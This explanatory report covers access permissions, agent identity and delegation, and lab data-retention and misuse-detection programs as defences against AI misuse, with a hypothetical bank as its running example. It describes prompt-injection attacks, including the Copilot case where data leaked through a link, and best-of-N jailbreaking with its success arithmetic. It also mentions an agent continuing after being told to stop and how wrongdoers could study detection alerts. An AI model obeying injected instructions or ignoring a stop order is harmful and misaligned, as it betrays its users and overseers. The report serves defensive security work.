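# Access Permissions Inside Companies as a Safeguard Against AI Misuse

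## What are internal access permissions meant to prevent?

Internal access permissions are the rules and software that determine which people and programs inside an organization may use a system, what data they can reach, and what they may do with it. Companies have used them for decades to protect payroll files and payment systems, and now apply them to artificial intelligence. A deploying organization, meaning a company that licenses an AI model from a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic and uses it to serve its staff or customers, has to decide who gets an account, which company records the model can draw on, and how much an AI agent may do. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, sending email, or changing records. The systems that manage these permissions are called identity and access management (IAM) systems.

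A hypothetical bank has 400,000 customers and 50 branches. Its tellers, loan officers and accountants use a licensed model in a chat window to draft letters and summarize files. The bank also runs an agent that can read the customer database and send email from the bank's address. A loan officer can ask the agent to tell everyone with an incomplete mortgage application what is missing, and it looks up the applications and emails the customers. This saves a day's work, but it also means that one program can both read the bank's most sensitive data and email it to anyone.

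### What only the employer knows

The bank has some outside help in preventing misuse. The lab has trained the model to refuse certain requests and may monitor its traffic, and the law punishes some of the misuse that these measures miss.

Trained refusals work best when a request is bad no matter who makes it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions in which hard safety boundaries outrank whatever a user wants, and its example is a request for help making a bomb. A model can refuse that without knowing the asker's job. "Summarize this customer's transactions since June" is harder, because it is routine from a loan officer weighing the customer's mortgage application and a serious breach of privacy from a teller whose ex-husband is the customer. The bank can distinguish the two requests by checking its personnel and loan records for the asker's job and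 an open application, though it probably has no record of the divorce, which limits what even the employer can check. The AI lab has none of this information. Anthropic, for instance, wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how its Claude models should behave, for its general-access models as a group, and no document of that kind can contain one bank's staffing. An employee can explain her reasons in the prompt, but a dishonest employee can give the same explanation.

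Refusals are also not fully reliable. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training a model never to do something only makes it unlikely to do it, and how unlikely depends on the input and the context. A check that correctly denies access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. But if database permissions block the teller's account from opening mortgage files, no phrasing will open them, barring a bug or a configuration mistake. Christodorescu and colleagues want both kinds of defense, along with user-level ones such as confirmations for sensitive actions.

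American computer-crime law depends partly on the permissions an employer sets. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used valid credentials to look up a license plate for a man who had offered him about $5,000 as part of an FBI sting. He had broken his department's rules, and prosecutors said he had also broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to exceed authorized access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Justice Barrett (2021) held for the Supreme Court that he had not. The provision covers people who obtain information from files, folders or databases that their access does not extend to, but not people who have bad motives for obtaining information they are already allowed to access. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry.

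Her opinion left open whether a gate has to be technical or can be a written policy. A federal appeals court addressed that question in a dispute between a debt collector and two employees. The company, NRA Group (2025), later attached the court's opinion to a Supreme Court filing. One employee, at home with COVID, had given a colleague her login to fetch a spreadsheet of passwords, although company policy forbade sharing credentials for any reason. The appeals court held that current employees who break a computer-use policy do not violate the Act if no code-based hacking is involved, and it pointed employers to claims such as breach of contract, fraud and negligence. Mealey's, in *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026), reported that the Supreme Court declined to review the case on March 30, 2026. The ruling therefore stands, but it does not set a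 nationwide rule.

So if a bank gives its tellers access to every customer's record and relies on a rule against snooping, a teller who snoops has probably not committed this federal crime. The bank can fire him afterward, and perhaps sue him. Banking regulators also don't dictate where a bank must restrict access. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* require a bank to consider access controls, dual control, segregation of duties and monitoring, among other measures, and to adopt those it concludes are appropriate.

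### The basic controls

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defines authentication as verifying the identity of a person, or another outside agent, who makes a request. A loan officer at the bank types a password and then confirms the login on her phone. The Federal Reserve's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* recommends this sort of multifactor authentication, or controls of equal strength, where a risk assessment finds a single proof of identity inadequate. But a login proves only that somebody holds the credential, meaning the password, key or token. At NRA Group, the network admitted the colleague under the sick employee's name.

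The next step is authorization, which means granting an identified person or program access to particular information. The bank can grant permission to read a record separately from permission to change it, so a teller might see a customer's address without being able to edit it.

Deciding this separately for each employee would be impractical in an organization of any size. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), written at the US standards agency NIST, proposed attaching permissions to roles. Its examples for a bank are teller, loan officer and accountant. An administrator assigns a new employee to a role, changes it when her job changes and removes it when she leaves. She cannot pass her permissions on to a colleague. In the paper's notation, a person $s$ can carry out a transaction $t$ only if $t \in TA(AR(s))$, where $AR(s)$ is the role in which the person is currently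 acting and $TA$ gives the transactions that the role permits. The "only if" leaves room for further conditions. The paper gives the example of a trainee supervisor who has the supervisor's role but only some of its transactions. A bank needs such conditions because all its loan officers share a role, but only one of them is handling a given customer's mortgage.

In 1992, Ferraiolo and Kuhn also used "transaction" to mean something more specific than reading or writing. A teller who posts a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different procedures. For the bank's agent, sending the missing-documents letter to the address on file is a transaction, and permission to do only that is much harder to abuse than a raw permission to send email.

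Under the older idea of least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. They saw the main benefit as limiting the damage from accidents and errors. Applying the principle requires knowing what the job is, which is tedious but feasible for a bank teller, whereas an AI agent may have no job until someone types a request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on one issue in a software project's tracker. It needs permission only to open that issue and write a comment. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions.

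Ideally, the bank would give its agent a task-scoped permission, granted for a single task and withdrawn when the task ends. There is no settled way to do this when an agent's actions are hard to predict. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to solve this problem.

Separation of duties is meant to prevent harms that take two steps by requiring a different person for each step. The usual example is a payment, which one person starts and another authorizes. A static version of the rule keeps the two roles permanently separate, so an accountant who can start payments can never authorize any. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this might be too rigid for commercial use and described a dynamic version, in which the accountant may hold both roles but cannot authorize a payment she started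 herself. The system then has to check who she is as well as her role. If she can start a payment and have an AI agent authorize it, one person has done both, even if the records show otherwise. The check therefore has to treat an agent and the employee directing it as the same party.

An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar idea, the "prescript," a rule to follow before access that creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access." At the bank, if the agent tries to email account numbers to an unfamiliar address, the message might sit in a queue until a supervisor releases it.

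An audit log records who or what took each action, when, and with what data, but it can't prevent misuse by itself, and someone has to read it. In the dispute at NRA Group, for example, the employee who shared her login had also been moving 200 to 300 debtor accounts a month into her own workgroup, which counted toward her bonus. She had permission to move some accounts, and there was evidence that she believed she was eligible, so this is not a clear case of misuse. But the records went back to 2019, and the audit that led to a warning came in early 2021, after she had complained about colleagues moving accounts the other way. With agents, the log also needs to record which employee the agent was working for, a link that Booth and colleagues list among the things to explore. Without that link, the bank would learn little more than that "the agent" opened 300 records.

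### Four kinds of harm

Insider misuse is the deliberate use of legitimate access for a purpose the organization forbids. The teller who has the model summarize her ex-husband's spending is one example. Van Buren is another, though it involved a police database rather than a model.

An outsider with stolen access can look much like an employee from inside the system. For example, someone might trick a loan officer into giving up her password, sign in as her, and ask the model for the wealthiest customers and their phone numbers. The loan officer never wanted this request made, so authentication can help by checking that the person signing in is really her.

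In an agent accident, nobody intends the harm and no attacker is involved. For example, a loan officer asks an agent to send letters about missing documents. Every login is genuine, but the agent matches names to the wrong rows and sends 3,000 applicants somebody else's income details.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. A fraudster might write to the bank's service address and include an instruction for the agent to look up another customer and reply with the details. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a real vulnerability to prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When the user asked for a summary of a message, a hidden prompt in it could take control of the assistant and make it search for private data and put that data into a harmless-looking link. If the user clicked the link,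 the data went to the attacker. They count this as a failure of least privilege, among other principles. Summarizing one message does not require searching the user's other mail.

Banks have faced this kind of deception before, when it targeted their employees. The Federal Reserve guidelines, which banks had to implement by July 2001, list controls to keep employees from giving customer information to people who seek it by fraud. The agent is harder to protect in one respect, because a bank can't simply forbid it to follow instructions that it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues note that some of those instructions are necessary, such as the documentation the agent needs to use a tool.

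In all four cases, the bank had granted the permission that was used to do the damage. The table shows what each control could do if it worked as designed. Its entries are deduced from how the controls work, without measurements.

| Control | Insider misuse | Stolen access | Agent accident | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Little effect | Prevent, if the thief lacks the second proof | Little effect | Little effect |
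| Roles and least privilege | Limit to what the job can reach | Limit to what the stolen account can reach | Limit to what the agent can reach | Limit to what the agent can reach |
| Separation of duties, approval gates | Prevent, unless two people collude | Prevent, unless the thief has both logins | Prevent, if the reviewer notices | Prevent, if the reviewer notices |
| Audit log | Reveal | Reveal | Reveal | Reveal |

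Narrow permissions are the only safeguard listed that helps against every harm without relying on someone to notice a problem. They also reduce usefulness the most. An agent that can read only one record at a time is safe but slow, and Christodorescu and colleagues treat the tradeoff between access and performance as one to settle separately for each task.

### What would count as success

An access control can reduce the number of misuse attempts, limit the damage from each attempt, or speed up detection. A bank could easily get one of these benefits without the others.

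Deterrence is the main way to reduce attempts. Tellers who believe somebody reviews their customer lookups may not try to misuse them. This works on people who have something to lose. There is nobody to deter when an AI agent causes harm by accident, and a fraudster abroad who sends emails containing injected instructions may not know or care what the bank records.

Least privilege should reduce the damage per attempt. If a teller's role covers only customers of her own branch, she can expose at most about 8,000 records instead of 400,000, though she may try just as often as before. This measure also includes attempts that a control blocks outright, which count as causing no damage.

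Speed of detection is how soon after the act someone at the bank finds out. At NRA Group, the colleague signed in with the borrowed password on January 6 and 7, 2021, and an internal investigation identified her on March 19, ten weeks later. Quick discovery can also reduce the damage if the misuse is still going on and the bank can shut off the account. A bank that starts reading its logs will find lookups it used to miss, so its count of incidents may rise in the first year even if its tellers behave as they did before.

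## How do companies give permissions to staff and AI agents?

### From login to email

Suppose a loan officer at the hypothetical bank asks the agent to email every customer whose mortgage application is missing a document. Several systems must allow the request before the first email goes out, and most of them do so without any information about what she typed.

The loan officer starts her day with single sign-on, proving her identity once to the bank's identity provider, the system that holds staff accounts. The identity provider then sends other programs a signed message confirming who she is, so the AI product never handles her password. Anthropic says on the product page for its corporate plan, *Claude Enterprise*, that employees sign in through their employer's existing identity provider and that administrators manage access and offboarding in one place. When the loan officer leaves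 the bank, closing her account with the identity provider should therefore shut her out of the model too, although permissions that other systems have already issued can keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

The signed message can also list the groups she belongs to, and the AI product uses those to give her the loan officers' role. An administrator has decided beforehand which models and tools come with that role. In Microsoft's security guidance for its Azure cloud, the company lists its approved models and publishers in a policy and sets the policy's effect to "Deny," so Azure blocks anyone who tries to deploy a different model. Microsoft also advises companies to restrict each function an agent can call to the minimum it needs. At the bank, the administrator might connect the loan officers' agent to the mortgage database and the email system, but not to payroll.

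The model can't open the database by itself. It writes a request that names a tool and some inputs, such as a search for incomplete applications. The software around the model then forwards the request with a token, a string of characters that grants access, somewhat like a hotel key card. These requests often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

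The database then checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, and covers the requested records. The email system makes a similar check when the agent tries to send something. Unlike the model's refusals, these checks don't depend on how anyone phrases a request, but they block only what the token doesn't cover. If the token covers all 400,000 customer files, the database will return any of them.

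### Whose permissions does the agent use?

The quickest option is to let the agent use the loan officer's permissions. She might give it her password, or run it on her laptop under her account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, describes giving credentials to agents as common and calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts." An agent can also ask for the password partway through a task, using MCP's feature for requesting more input from the user. MCP's documentation warns against using that feature for sensitive information.

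When an agent borrows the loan officer's permissions, it can access everything she can, and the database log records its actions under her name. If 300 files are opened under her name at three in the morning, the bank can't tell from the log entry whether she or the agent opened them. The bank loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that the person can't plausibly deny it. One advantage of borrowing is that an agent working for a teller can't open mortgage files that the teller can't open.

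A shared service account belongs to a program, and the agent uses it for every employee who makes a request. The log lists the service account rather than the employee, and the agent can access whatever the account can, no matter who is asking. If a bank uses one account to serve tellers, loan officers and accountants, it will be tempted to give that account the permissions of all three.

Service accounts often log in with a static API key, a long password that one program presents to another and that may stay valid for years. NIST points out that the key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. At the bank, a programmer who copied the key from a configuration file could query the database from home, and the log would record the queries under the agent's account as usual.

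The third option is to give the agent its own identity and have the loan officer delegate some of her authority to it. The log can then record both the agent's name and hers. NIST recommends this arrangement, in which the company gives each agent credentials and permissions and ties them to the person or system operating it. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) add in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that an agent may alternate between working for a user and working alone. The bank's agent might answer the loan officer's questions during the day and check all pending applications overnight. At night it has no user whose permissions it could borrow, so it needs its own. The log also needs to show whether the agent was working for a user or alone.

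Let $U$ be everything the loan officer may do, $A$ everything the bank lets this agent do for anyone, and $G$ everything she or an administrator has granted for the present use. An agent that borrows her access can do anything in $U$, and an agent on a shared account can do anything in $A$. An agent with delegated authority can do only what lies in $U \cap A \cap G$, if the system enforces all three limits. This set is never larger than $U$ or $A$ and is usually much smaller.

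| Arrangement | Name in the database log | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows the user's permissions | The loan officer | Everything she can reach |
| Shared service account | The service account | Everything the account can reach, for every user |
| Own identity with delegated authority | The agent and the loan officer | Only what both may reach and the grant covers |

### How delegation works

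The usual technology for delegation is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another without revealing her password. The agent's software sends the loan officer to the bank's authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes, such as "read mortgage applications" and "send email." She signs in and approves the list, unless an administrator has already approved it for everyone in her role. The server then issues a token that specifies its permissions, the system that should accept it and when it expires. The agent presents the token to the database, which checks it before returning any data.

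Even with OAuth, if the database records only the user's name from the token, its log will look just as it would if she had shared her password. Scopes can also be very broad. Permission to "read email" normally covers the whole mailbox, even when the task concerns one message. NIST lists several newer specifications that address problems like these. One, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request much more specific permissions, so the bank could in principle issue a task-scoped permission for only the 212 incomplete applications. Another, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents, so that an agent delegating work to a second agent passes on less authority than it has.

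Tokens can also be stolen, and an ordinary token works for whoever presents it. A specification called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes the sender prove that it also holds a secret cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The agent must also first prove its own identity. NIST suggests doing this with SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, so the agent doesn't need a static key.

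An agent that controls a screen can click through the bank's loan software in a browser where the loan officer has already signed in. South and colleagues warn that such agents bypass the authorization controls built for requests between programs. In practice, the agent uses the loan officer's permissions again, whatever the bank has set up elsewhere.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes the main danger of a shared account. A computing company let its customers use a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. One customer told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer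 had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

A deputy in this sense is any program that acts for someone else while holding permissions of its own. It is confused when it uses its own permissions for a request that the other person had no right to make. If the bank's agent runs on a shared account, a teller who can't open mortgage files can ask the agent to summarize her ex-husband's file. The database returns the file because the request is valid and comes from an account with the right permissions. Only the agent's software could have stopped her, by checking her role before passing the request on. If the bank relies on the model to make that check, she can keep rephrasing her request until the model lets it through.

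Delegated authority prevents the teller from using an agent to open mortgage files, because the agent's token is limited to her own permissions, which don't include them. It helps less against prompt injection. For example, a fraudster's email might contain hidden instructions telling the loan officer's agent to send him another customer's details. The loan officer is allowed to open that customer's file, so a token that covers all her work would allow the theft. A token limited to the sender's own application would stop it. Limiting the grant $G$ therefore protects more against injection than giving the agent its own name, although the name makes it easier to work out afterward what happened.

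Combining data causes a subtler problem. The loan officer may be entitled to open any single application, but an agent can read thousands and list every customer who lost a job this year. No check on an individual record would catch this. In their February 2026 concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues ask, without proposing a solution, how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined and whether the user has a right to the combined answer.

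### Files that too many people can open

An assistant that inherits its user's access can also expose old mistakes in the company's permissions. Suppose that in 2019 someone in the bank's personnel department saved a spreadsheet of branch managers' salaries in a folder open to all staff. Any teller could have opened it, but none did, because nobody knew it was there and its name, "Q3 final v2," didn't mention salaries. Then the bank introduces an assistant that searches every file its user can open. A teller asks what branch managers earn, and the assistant answers from the spreadsheet. The access check worked correctly, but the salaries had stayed private because they were hard to find, and the assistant made them easy to find.

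Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, draws on the company files that the user already has permission to view. In 2024 Microsoft introduced a setting called Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits Copilot and company-wide search to a list of up to 100 approved sites while administrators review who can open what. Users can still find some files outside the list, including ones they own or have recently opened. Microsoft probably built the setting because some customers' permissions were too loose, but this doesn't show how many companies have the problem or how often employees have read files they shouldn't have.

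NIST also lists "entitlements creep" among the old problems that agents are likely to make worse. People build up permissions when they change jobs and keep their old access. For example, a loan officer who used to work in personnel may still be able to open personnel files. Even if she has forgotten this, an assistant that searches on her behalf will include those files.

Companies can remedy this by fixing their sharing settings and labeling sensitive files, preferably before anyone switches the assistant on. Microsoft's recommended controls for AI applications include finding, classifying and labeling sensitive data. Companies may not have long to do this after launch, because employees can adopt an assistant quickly. Anthropic reports that 49% of employees at Smartsheet, a software company, were actively using Claude Enterprise within two and a half weeks of its company-wide launch.

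### What administrators can set, and what the logs miss

Most of these controls come only with the more expensive plans. Anthropic states that its individual and team plans lack the identity management, data controls and audit infrastructure of the enterprise plan. OpenAI and Google also sell business versions of their assistants with single sign-on and administrator settings. A bank's controls therefore don't apply when an employee pastes a customer's file into a personal account.

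In Claude Enterprise, the customer can also set how long the service retains data. A bank that deletes conversations after 30 days leaves less for a thief to steal, but it can't check in June what a teller asked in March. One agreement covers the chat assistant, the coding agent Claude Code and the office agent Claude Cowork, so the customer doesn't need a separate security review for each. This could be a risk if the bank reviews all three as chat assistants, because an agent that runs commands needs tighter limits than an assistant that drafts letters. Anthropic says all its own employees work under the same governance model it offers customers, which suggests confidence in the product but doesn't measure how much misuse the controls prevent.

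In its Azure guidance, Microsoft tells companies to separate the people who develop a model from those who review its security and those who deploy it, and to log every attempt to register or deploy a model, including failed ones. It also recommends "safety meta-prompts," which are standing instructions for a model to refuse malicious requests and ignore attempts to override its rules. Microsoft rates these as "must have," along with a policy that allows only approved models. Azure itself enforces the list of approved models, whereas a meta-prompt works only as long as the model follows it. The guidance has separate entries for least privilege and for human approval of an agent's actions, so Microsoft evidently doesn't expect meta-prompts to be enough.

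Each arrangement leaves gaps in the logs. The AI product can record what the loan officer asked and which tools the model called, while the database can record which files somebody opened. To connect these records, the bank needs an identifier that appears in both, and with a shared account the database may have nothing that identifies her. If she runs an agent on her own laptop, the commands it issues there may never reach a central log, and NIST notes that local agents make it hard even to keep a central list of agents. An agent that works through her browser leaves entries that look like her own clicks. She can also copy an answer from her screen onto paper without leaving a record.

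Even a complete log of actions would leave out the reasons for them. The bank might see that the agent opened a file but not whether the loan officer wanted it opened, the model misunderstood her, or a hidden instruction caused it. Storing the prompt and everything the agent read would help, but it would create another large collection of sensitive data to protect. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a way that nobody can tamper with. Intent is harder to log because a model's explanation of its own actions may be wrong.

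### Standards in progress

The concept paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Many of its questions are basic. Should an agent have a permanent identity, or one that lasts only for a single task? What counts as strong authentication for a program with no phone or fingerprint? How does an agent prove that it has authority for a particular action? A company buying an agent today has to settle these questions, and usually does so by accepting its vendor's choices.

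Booth and colleagues limited the proposed project to agents that companies run on their own systems, where they have more control, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The project would cover the bank's mortgage agent but not a customer's personal agent that signs in to the bank's website with the customer's password. NIST considers cases like the customer's agent harder because the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

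The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk Galluzzo was due to give on November 10. The description still refers to the project as planned. The center has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The center now uses "SI," for "super intelligence," in place of "AI.") The blog series that began in August continued on October 27 with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). None of these publications is the practice guide that the concept paper named as the project's ultimate goal.

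Guidance on tokens in general is more complete. In September, NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They recommend how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). Much of this should apply to agents too, since a stolen token works the same way whether a person or a program was using it. NIST also plans security controls for particular kinds of AI system, with separate sets for single agents and for groups of agents working together.

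The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, goes further in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), which make companies that buy AI responsible for designing, implementing and enforcing controls within their own organizations, even though another company built the model. The guidelines explain what the customer must do for each control in the association's AI Controls Matrix, a catalog of security controls in 18 domains.

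In the audit domain, much of the customer's work is checking its supplier. The matrix calls for independent assessments at least once a year. The customer should read the provider's assessment, look for gaps that affect its own use, and check whether the provider has fixed critical findings. It should also agree with the provider on who is responsible for which control, and document how it has configured the service. A bank could probably do all of that while its agent still ran on a shared account with a key in a configuration file. But if the bank documents the configuration honestly, it has to record which account the agent uses and what that account can open. An auditor can then ask why a program that sends reminders about missing documents needs access to 400,000 customer files.

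## How far do AI labs rely on their customers' controls?

The lab that licensed the model to the bank is unlikely to ask the auditor's question. Under its contract, the bank is responsible for what tellers and agents do with the model and decides how to control them. Labs also look for misuse themselves. In 2026 large customers objected to how Anthropic did this, and are now taking over part of the work.

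### What the contracts require

A usage policy lists what an AI lab's customers may not do with its models, such as write malware or run scams. A company that buys access agrees to follow the policy and is responsible for how its employees use the models. OpenAI explicitly requires customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs it doesn't store after processing, to make sure that their users follow its policies. It also has to approve each of these customers beforehand. OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, so a customer that opts out takes on some of the monitoring.

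OpenAI doesn't tell these customers how to do it. The bank could set up narrow roles, approval gates and a weekly review of the logs, or it could only send everyone a memo. Google Cloud's standard terms have long been just as general, requiring customers to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized use. Anthropic's Usage Policy of September 2025 was more specific on one point, requiring a qualified professional to review a model's advice before it reached consumers in fields such as law, health care and finance. The bank would have needed this kind of approval gate if its agent told customers which mortgage to take, but the rule did not limit which files the agent could open.

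A lab can cut off a customer that breaks its rules. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which doesn't count companies separately. A ban is a clumsy response to misuse by one bank teller, because it also cuts off everyone else at the bank. OpenAI has reserved a milder option called Safety Retention. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can notify a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero data retention. It may then store the exchanges that its classifiers (programs that sort text by type) mark as possible violations, and have people read them.

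### Why labs want to keep the prompts

A lab can only respond to misuse that it finds. If a lab checked each exchange as it happened and then discarded it, the lab would catch someone who asks outright for a virus but could overlook misuse that looks harmless in any single exchange.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 1% and 300 attempts, that is about 95%. Real variations aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different. A system that retains the first 50 near-identical prompts can block the account before the attacker reaches 300, which it couldn't do if it checked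 each prompt in isolation.

Attackers can also divide the work among agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which attackers targeted roughly 50 organizations. One agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check on any one of those agents might have found only a routine technical task. Agent accidents can be hard to detect for the same reason. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop, which is easier to recognize when the earlier instruction is available.

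These examples show that a lab needs to keep some logs, but they don't show for how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has never argued that detection requires 30 days. A patient attacker could spread the work over a longer period than the lab's logs cover.

### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. The release came with a rule that prompts and outputs would be kept for 30 days on every platform.

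Consumers and most users of the Claude Enterprise chat assistant saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected companies that had negotiated zero-retention agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* advised them that the rule overrode those agreements.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system had flagged it, and every access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter. A bank uses the same kinds of control on its tellers, but here it had to trust Anthropic to run them.

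Three days after the release, customers lost access to both models for an unrelated reason. InfoQ (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had withdrawn them for all users at Anthropic's request, and that Anthropic cited a US export-control directive. Some teams had already turned on data sharing for a whole AWS account to use the models, and the looser setting stayed in place until they changed it back. Fable 5 later returned, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, which lists the models under the retention rule, shows it as generally available.

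Many customers accepted the reason for the data retention rule but still could not use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets a new vendor store its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, requires a company to justify storing personal data but does not forbid storing it for 30 days, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too strong.

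OpenAI saw an opportunity and, on August 19, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing and promised to keep offering zero data retention. On September 1, Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, together with Claude Fable 5.1. Willing described this as Anthropic backing away from its retention requirement, but The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The main change is that customers can now hold the data themselves.

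Anthropic also lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention until the new system is ready for them. Until then, the June rule's protection against misuse that is spread over many requests doesn't cover those customers. Anthropic still checks each request as it arrives, and it can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

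Suppose the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic and turns on all three options in the new system: its own storage, its own encryption keys and fully automated review. When a loan officer's agent sends a prompt, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check it. The prompt and the reply then go into the bank's cloud storage, and Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The bank encrypts the data, decides which employees may open it and logs each access. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the bank pays its cloud provider for the storage.

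Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs that someone is using stolen credentials. These systems have to process readable text, so the bank's keys don't hide the conversations from them. But neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the content.

When the programs find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can collect the alert from the bank's storage or have it sent to the software that receives the team's other alerts. To find out what happened, someone on the team has to open the stored conversations. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and then reports back to Anthropic.

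If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the detection instead, and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. Two days later, it did not yet support Microsoft's cloud. Applying through the form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page does not guarantee access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers have zero data retention through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, without sharing it with Anthropic. The same page describes customer-held keys and storage as planned features, although Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the services in the beta. A bank that uses Bedrock should check whether its account has these features before zero retention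 ends.

OpenAI's system divides the work in much the same way, except that OpenAI learns about every alert.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Stores prompts and outputs | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer or OpenAI |
| Holds the encryption keys | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer |
| Runs detection | Anthropic, Amazon or Google | OpenAI |
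| Receives the full alert | The customer | The customer |
| Reviews flagged conversations | The customer | The customer |
| What reaches the lab | The customer's report | The type and severity of each alert |

OpenAI can use the type and severity to decide whether to act against an account. A customer that disagrees can appeal and may choose to share the conversations as evidence. The one exception to the privacy promise is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

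### What happens to an alert

A lab's customer is often the best judge of an alert. If the bank's agent spent a night probing the customer database for weaknesses, a reviewer at Anthropic might think it was an attack, but the bank's security team would know whether it had ordered a test. The team can also call the employee whose name is on the account, and it is already cleared to see the customer files that appear in the conversations.

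Help Net Security warned security managers that they now had to provide the staff to review alerts. Wells Fargo, which helped design the system, presumably has people watching for alerts around the clock, but the hypothetical bank with 50 branches might have four people in security, who go home at six and already get more alerts than they can read.

The problem is more serious when the customer is the wrongdoer. A small company might claim to test other firms' security while actually breaking into them. Its Safety Cases would go to the people committing the crime, who could use them to learn which behavior the system detects. Anthropic's eligibility check should keep out most such companies. It is less likely to help with a respectable company whose security team reports to the executive who ordered the misuse, or with a company that would prefer not to admit a breach.

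Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor its page on covered models sets a deadline for customers to review a Safety Case or specifies what happens if they ignore it. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but if the alert goes only to the customer, Anthropic may not know it has a reason to. OpenAI's design is stronger here because OpenAI finds out that something looked wrong even if the customer never responds. But OpenAI must then decide what to do without seeing the conversation, so it will probably restrict some honest customers by mistake.

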